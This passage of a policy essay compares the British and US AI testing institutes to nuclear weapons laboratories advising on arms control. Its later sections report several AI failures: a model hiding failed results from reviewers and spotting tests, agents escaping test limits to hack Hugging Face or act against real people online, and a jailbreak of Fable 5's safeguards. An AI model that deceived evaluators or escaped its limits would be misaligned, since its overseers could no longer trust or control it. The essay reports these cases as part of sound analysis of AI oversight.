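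A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The White House did not reply to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed officials in two governments. It is enough to believe that somebody made the request, but the exact terms are unclear.

The evidence is firmer for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the White House, which is plausible, but Anthropic has not said so. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted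 the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing. The reports are vaguer about what OpenAI did.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose account The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

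Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the interruption could have been longer or shorter. The best evidence that it ended is the institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the launch, which shows that OpenAI was sharing models again. The test doesn't show whether Anthropic was, since the institute has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

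The American request had some logic. If a new model can break into well-defended networks, a government will want to protect its own before more people get the model, even allies. Officials had also asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. But the institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so a delay of a few weeks can easily mean that the institute doesn't test a model until after it is released.

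The most important point for arms control is that the request came from a foreign government. Only the US government could have cut the weapons laboratories off from American warheads, and it can also cut the British institute off from American models. The United States would have to be a party to any serious agreement on limiting AI. If Britain wanted its institute to check that American companies were keeping to a limit, it would need the cooperation of the US government, whose own compliance would be in question.

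Britain has depended on American permission before. It lost its three planned nuclear tests when Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993.

### The case for voluntary access

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and would need legislation to get that power. Ministers have so far preferred not to change this. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament in April 2026 that Britain should regulate nearly all AI systems where people use them, which means relying on the rules for banks, hospitals and other users. He described the institute's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

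In another answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said in March that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in AI models and that working closely with companies let both sides share information. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister saying in June that developers respected the institute very much and "that is why it has early access".

A good argument for voluntary access is that a company that trusts its testers may give them more than a law would require. A statute could require OpenAI to provide a model, but it would be harder to write one that required its engineers to be helpful. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, which outside testers usually lack. Companies also benefit, because skilled people look for flaws in their products at no charge.

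In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief.

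Dodds's example is slightly unfair to the institute, which cannot block a company's releases. It is a better argument against the whole arrangement, in which the institute can find a problem but the company decides what to do about it.

The events of September are a more serious problem for the government's case. Developers presumably respected the institute as much then as they had in June, but it still lost access when the developers' own government objected.

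Companies also share models more readily when the tests help them. A developer wants to know about a flaw that criminals could exploit, and can often fix it. It has much less reason to help an institute that may advise ministers to accept a cap on training. The institute's tests of about 30 models are therefore good evidence that companies will cooperate with tests for exploitable flaws, but weak evidence that they would cooperate with tests that could lead to a cap.

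A legal right of access would deal with part of this. Parliament could require developers to submit models to the institute before offering them in Britain, and companies that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply. The American government would be harder to deal with. If its instructions to a company conflicted with the British law, the company could launch late in Britain or not at all, which might embarrass British ministers more than a missed test would.

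Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on pre-release tests. They want it to support a British industry of independent AI testers and do more research on subjects such as verification, which would be useful to a treaty no matter who owned the models. They may be right that this would make the institute harder to sideline. But if an agreement limited what the newest models could do, somebody would still have to test them.

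### The companies' contribution to the biosecurity laboratory

On 24 October 2026, thirteen days after the Telegraph's report, the government announced a plan that included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million of public money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. EconoTimes notes that the companies' contributions are resources and services, not cash. Google DeepMind is also due to collaborate.

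The companies' promised support could therefore be worth twice the laboratory's public funding. The comparison somewhat overstates what they would spend, because a credit probably costs a company much less to provide than its face value. But the laboratory may depend on these contributions more than their monetary value implies. It can get money from the Treasury if a company withdraws, but only OpenAI can give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

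The weapons laboratories depended on the government they advised, whereas this laboratory will depend partly on companies whose products it may have to criticise. That could make its leaders slower to publish unfavourable findings. The danger seems smaller than if the companies paid its salaries, because losing OpenAI's credits would end some experiments but would not force the director to dismiss anyone.

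The arrangement may also give the companies a reason to stay on good terms with Britain, since they will have put their names to a public project there. It does not solve the problem that arose in September, because both of the large contributors are American and the White House could ask them to withhold models from this laboratory too.

### Standing with ministers and Parliament

The National Cyber Security Centre, rather than the AI institute, is Britain's official national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI", as the science secretary put it in 2025. The two work together, which can help the institute because British companies already listen to the centre. After the institute published the Zero Energy results, for example, the centre drew on them to urge organisations to reassess their risks.

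The institute has good access to the top of government. Leung advised the prime minister while she was its chief technology officer, and Burnham has cited the institute's views to MPs. Its place in Whitehall is less settled. The address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that by September 2026 Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's website still describes it as part of DSIT.

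The committee had written to ask Narayan about several OpenAI agents that escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MPs clearly want expert help with such incidents but have not always found the institute easy to reach. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no confirmation for almost two months. The institute then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away.

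A small institute busy with new models may simply have handled the request badly. But the American laboratory directors had to answer senators in public. A British government needs less from its legislature, because it can normally ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons votes against it. The institute can therefore do a good deal with only the confidence of ministers, as long as they want the agreement and have a majority.

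## The US centre for testing AI and its changing mandate

Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American, and no foreign government can block the US centre's access to them. This should make its job easier than that of its British counterpart. But three years after its founding, the centre has a fraction of the British institute's funding and no permanent director, and it says very little in public. Officials outside the centre made the US government's decision to restrict two of the world's most capable models in June 2026.

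### Founded without a law

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. NIST already tested facial recognition software that developers submitted voluntarily, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that an AI institute could do much the same for general-purpose models.

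In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release. It published its first results that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and found improvement in all three. Using publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), they also got the model to give answers it should have refused. A month later the institute reported that OpenAI's o1 was better than comparable models in some areas and worse in others. This was officially a pre-deployment evaluation, but the report appeared 13 days after the full model went on sale.

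The agreements did not require any of this to be public and did not cover every frontier company, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. So a later administration could stop publication without breaking a promise.

Congress had not passed a law creating the institute. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and within days ordered a review of everything officials had done under it. In March 2025, Brookings urged Congress to make the institute permanent. The institute survived, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes significant changes there at the start of Trump's term. It also describes an expectation that the institute would shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development.

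Later in 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed centre "pro-innovation, pro-science". Its duties, as listed on its NIST web page, now include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Slides from NIST (2026) list five priorities. Two are to promote the use of American AI at home and abroad, and a third is to track competition with China.

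An arms control adviser has to track a rival's progress, but guarding against foreign regulation fits that role much less well. The weapons laboratories' official task was to keep the weapons working, and a president could ask them whether a given treaty would allow that. If a president asked the centre whether to accept an international limit on AI, its duty to guard against foreign regulation would already incline it to say no. A future administration could change the centre's mandate as easily as this one did.

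### Testing Chinese models

Much of the centre's best-known work has been on models from China. It published an evaluation that found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's open models, and it has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The centre can study an open Chinese model for as long as it likes, but it needs an American company's agreement to examine that company's unreleased models. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, knew American warheads far better than Soviet ones.

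The evaluations have won the centre some support in Congress. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised them in a letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He wrote that the centre's work helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms and that leading American companies trusted its experts.

That support is useful, but a report criticising a Chinese product is easy for Congress to like. It is weak evidence that senators would back the centre in a dispute with an American company. Chinese officials would also have reason to discount the findings of a body that promotes American AI. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured both nuclear explosions, which gave the two governments a common set of results to argue about. The centre's evaluations of Chinese models give the US and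 Chinese governments no such shared results.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, with which the administration had been in a legal fight since February. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else.

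On either account, the centre lost a director with recent experience inside two frontier AI companies. Few people have that experience, and fewer would take a government job. If having worked at a particular company can disqualify a candidate, the centre will find it harder to learn first-hand how companies build frontier models.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. In May he announced wider testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, saying they would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest". The Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website that month and, Transformer reports, gave no explanation. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk. He was still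 doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press published an investigation of the centre, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Despite this turnover, many people consider the staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. It names Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions. But the centre is small. In July, before Fall left, it probably had no more than 65 staff, since the British institute had about 200, more than three times as many.

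### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new process for testing frontier models. The administration had been working on it since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre.

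Under the order, the agencies develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". The model's developer can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

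An international limit on frontier models would need a very similar threshold, because the parties would have to agree which models the limit covered. In the United States, the NSA now makes that decision for cyber abilities, and it has far more money, secrecy and standing with presidents than the centre. It could become the American technical authority on this part of AI. But the order's threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would apparently fall outside it.

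The Congressional Research Service also warned that companies could decline to take part, that the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order left unclear which organisations would do the technical work and who would pay for it, so the centre could do some of it. In July Transformer cited a report that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, though nobody outside government can check what that role is.

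Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute lost access to some new models that autumn after a White House request.

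A secret framework is of little use in negotiations, because a foreign government cannot decide whether to adopt the US definition of a dangerous model without knowing what it is. American and Soviet scientists, by contrast, agreed on their methods before the 1988 nuclear tests.

### The halt to public reports

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. In a letter of 30 June, Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again. ABC News reported that by August others in Congress were asking about the halt, and that in November the centre had still not resumed publishing.

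The halt may not have covered everything. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the centre's assessment of it is on the NIST website. Either the centre published it just before the instruction arrived or officials made an exception for a Chinese model.

On 28 October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The questions concern processes that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly two thirds correctly. The models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might have a harmful use.

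The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is a sensible way for a small agency to get a good test. It also meant that a contractor announced the findings and explained them to the press.

The centre would not necessarily lose authority by staying silent. Secrecy strengthened the weapons laboratories' position, and a secret report that the president reads before making a decision matters more than a public one he ignores. But outsiders could see that presidents and generals consulted the laboratory directors, who also testified in public. There is much less evidence that anyone in power listens to the centre.

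The centre also looks less useful than the British institute in the public record. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 credits the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, as does Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Neither document lists any found by the centre, according to Transformer. The centre may have found some and told the companies privately, but senators and foreign governments have no way of knowing whether it did.

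### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. The ban included foreigners living in the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

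The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The fullest account of the reasons for it is Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

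Anthropic argued that this was not unusual. When it tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, including some from other companies, many found the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the Amazon researchers had found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards without reaching the dangerous abilities they were meant to block. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

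On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff at the centre seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that their evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

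The centre had more to do once the controls were in place. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding probably made it easier to lift the controls, although Transformer attributes the decision to pressure from Bessent and Wiles.

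The public knows the centre's verdict only because Anthropic, the company it was testing, reported it. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favourable verdict, and the centre could not publish its own version. The centre's staff could also have checked whether weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which was the main factual question in the dispute. If they did check, they have not been able to say so publicly.

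According to Hecker, the laboratory directors could have determined General Shalikashvili's 1995 advice on nuclear testing, but nobody has suggested that Fall could have stopped the export controls by calling them unnecessary.

The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month. At its request, OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a general release in July. The government's testing centre again had only a minor role. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

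The June episode shows that the US government can use its existing powers to take a frontier model off the market almost at once. This would help enforce an agreement, although export controls on a finished model would not stop a company from training a new one or using it internally. The government lacked an accepted way to decide whether a particular model was dangerous enough to justify the action.

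### The budget and the House bill

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the centre. The estimates differ mainly because of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank, estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year to do the work the government has given it.

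The centre's budget is tiny by Washington's standards, and few people there defend its size. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the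 centre needed. House rules had also limited the amount the bill could offer to $20 million. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to decide each year whether to provide the money.

The bill does not appear to have moved past the committee vote. It will lapse unless the full House and the Senate both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want job security. It would do less about the centre's lack of influence. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, and the bill would mostly put its present functions into law. The directors of the weapons laboratories are in a stronger position because their yearly assessment goes to the president.

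### Super Intelligence

The centre got its current name after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order and a new task force that followed it. The change of name brought no new powers, but foreign officials seeking to work with the centre would now encounter its third name in three years.

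On the same day, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ABC News quotes Trump asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Details followed on 3 December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

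The centre has no publicly known part in the accord. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The White House has not said that NIST will write the accord's standards, although writing standards is NIST's speciality. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead require frontier companies to have an auditor and put the centre in charge of licensing the auditors.

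Outside auditors can find problems, and a company may tell them things it would keep from the government. But under an international agreement, someone has to be accountable to other countries for American companies' compliance. An auditor hired by a company is poorly suited to that role, and a government that has not examined the models itself can only pass on what the auditor reports.

### Closer to the White House

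On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same arrangement.

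Six months before the change, in about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The White House reportedly had Burns removed at about the same time.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. The worry is reasonable, but the centre already had little independence. While it answered to the Commerce Department, officials had blocked one director and stopped the public reports. Its distance from the White House had mainly excluded it from decisions.

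Others argue that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the first claim. The people who decided what to do about Fable 5 were mostly in or close to the White House, and a tester working nearby could perhaps have told them early on whether weaker models could do the same things. Kratsios, who will now oversee the three officials, has already said that the centre needs more resources, but in November its allocation was still $10 million.

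The centre's officials will be closer to the president than before, but so will many other people who could compete with them for influence. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI “Super Intelligence Force”* reports that he set up the task force after meeting the companies' leaders.

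The bigger difficulty for arms control is winning the Senate's support. The laboratory directors' assurance about New START in 2010 influenced senators partly because the directors worked for contractors and were not on the president's staff. The three officials moving from the centre have not been publicly named, and presidents have often refused to let White House advisers testify to Congress. The three may give Trump excellent advice about whether to accept a limit on AI, but if he accepted one, he would still need senators from the other party to believe it was safe, and they would have little reason to take his own staff's word for it.

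## The institutes' part in AI diplomacy

While officials were moving the US centre closer to the White House, Britain's AI Security Institute was advising its own government in public. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were giving AI more and more of the work of building AI. Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next afternoon, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. This is the closest any AI institute has come to advising on an arms control agreement.

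Burnham's government had already said in September, before the directors sent their letter, that it would use its G20 presidency to promote global AI rules (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The day before the directors wrote, Burnham had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. The letter therefore gave public support to a policy he already wanted. General Shalikashvili's question to the weapons laboratories in 1995 was a harder test of authority, because the laboratories' answer could have changed his advice.

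### What the letter claimed

According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. They also said there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable models. Companies are using AI to develop their next models. If this continues, AI development could speed up just as people become less able to monitor the systems doing it. The directors were "highly uncertain" but concluded that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them.

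This process is commonly called recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build an even better one.

The claim about safety methods is easier to defend than the forecast. Testing can't prove that a method doesn't exist, but a single convincing counterexample would refute the claim, and any company that had one would have strong commercial reasons to show it. The forecast needs more support, because handing research to AI might not speed it up much if it still has to wait for scarce computing power, and better AI might also produce better ways of monitoring AI. The directors' stated uncertainty therefore seems right.

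### Figures from the companies

The letter's evidence that AI is already building AI came from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

Neither figure directly measures how much faster research is going. OpenAI's number depends on the price it puts on its own computing, and measures how much the agents were used, not what they discovered. Anthropic's estimate relied on ratings by its own models and depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. Still, small changes in definition can't explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

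The institute could hardly have produced these figures itself, because it would need a company's internal records to find out how the company divides its research between people and machines.

This dependence worries even people who take the danger seriously. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that governments should heed Anthropic's warnings about AI, but not let them become a pretext for entrenching American companies or increasing rivalry with Beijing. A company can be sincere about a risk and still benefit if the resulting rules suit it better than its competitors.

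### The institute's own measurements

The institute has much better evidence of how quickly abilities are growing. It measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unassisted, based on the time a human expert would need. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the old rate and more than fivefold at the new one.

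This supports the claim that progress is speeding up, at least in one field. It doesn't show that AI-run research is the cause, because companies have also been spending more on computing and might have made similar progress without such research.

The institute has also tested whether people can keep track of what AI systems are doing. Developers often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Two days after Burnham's appearance, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening in the models the institute had tested before release.

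Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers during the institute's evaluation. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. The figure rose to 51 per cent when the model could also see the written reasoning, although one would expect the extra information to help. Perhaps the reasoning contained excuses that misled the model, but that is a guess.

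In 85 per cent of runs, the model identified the situation as a possible test. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on testing, because a model may behave better in a suspected test than in ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Nuclear tests don't have this problem, since a bomb gives the same yield whether or not inspectors have put a measuring cable next to it.

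The AI Security Institute has itself lost control of AI agents. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff had set agents a cyber security challenge 122 times, using several models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

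Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but because the set-up was permissive, this figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The result does show that professional testers of dangerous models can fail to notice one acting against outsiders until data starts to leave the testers' organisation.

The institute has good evidence of its own about what models can do and how monitoring fails, but it had to rely on the companies for evidence about AI-run research, the reason the directors gave for urgency. The institute also has an interest in being heard, much as the laboratories did, since the latest budget allocated another £500 million to a group of programmes that includes frontier AI testing. But in its most recent known forecasting mistake, it underestimated the models, expecting its hardest cyber range to last longer than it did.

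### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, which brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
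- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these would limit a model's capabilities or the computing power a company may use to train it. The compact is closer to a set of duties for developers than to a test ban, although the control guardrail, read strictly, could forbid a company from training a model it cannot control.

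The guardrail on independent checks is the easiest to verify today. An outside body can establish which experts examined a model, for how long and with what access. The quality of the examination is harder to judge. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed this problem after leading companies promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. A company could therefore satisfy the guardrail by admitting testers who are biased in its favor or not very skilled.

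A company's competitors could test its models, since they have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This would have resembled Livermore's reviews of Los Alamos, except that the two laboratories had the same owner, which could order them to cooperate.

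Outsiders could verify only part of the transparency guardrail. They could check whether a company published a risk report, or met a deadline after an incident became known. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours. The AI institute found its own July incident on the 28th and published an account on 4 August. But incidents that nobody reports are much harder to find. The institute noticed its own because it could see its own network traffic, and an inspector would need similar access inside a company.

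Some of the public benefit guardrail can also be tested. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Governments could agree on a similar test, requiring a model's safeguards to withstand a certain amount of effort by skilled attackers. They would still have to deal with open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. No inspector could certify that AI is "a force for good", though opinion polls could measure whether the public thinks so.

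The control guardrail has no agreed measure. The directors had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model does what its developers intend, so a company could not prove that it complied. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. It is also unclear where the limit would be. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Most people would probably say that humans are still in control if AI leads 26 per cent of a company's research under human supervision, but they might disagree about 60 per cent, or about what supervision means when the reviewers are mostly AI as well.

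The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments argued for years about whether particular explosions exceeded that limit, but they agreed on the limit itself. The compact's central principle does not yet have an agreed threshold.

In 1963 the nuclear powers banned only the tests they could detect. If the G20 countries do the same, they will probably agree on incident reports and access for evaluators, and mention control only in the preamble. Such an agreement would be worth having because both measures would help governments find out how much research AI is really doing, but it would not limit the danger described in the letter.

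### Standards before the Miami meeting

The institute is supposed to help fill the gap. Before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, it will publish details of proposed international standards for discussion. It can draw on the technical guidance it published in October on problems that arise while companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

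Writing standards would give the institute more influence over an agreement than it has had by writing warnings, because a standard determines what counts as compliance. In 1977, a US Air Force panel chose too small a correction for Soviet geology, which made legal nuclear tests look like violations for more than a decade. A badly chosen test of whether humans control an AI system could likewise make compliant systems look like violations, or miss real violations if it were too easy to pass.

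Governments have little time to study the proposals before the Miami summit, so agreement there seems unlikely. But the British presidency then has most of a year before its own summit, and an early draft gives other countries' experts something to criticise.

The United States may be the hardest country to persuade. The US centre's official duties include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and nearly every company affected by a strict standard on frontier models would be American or Chinese. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible because a British law alone would do little about companies based in California. But the United States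 stopped its own nuclear tests before it negotiated a comprehensive ban, while Britain is asking other countries to accept guardrails that it has not yet put into law.

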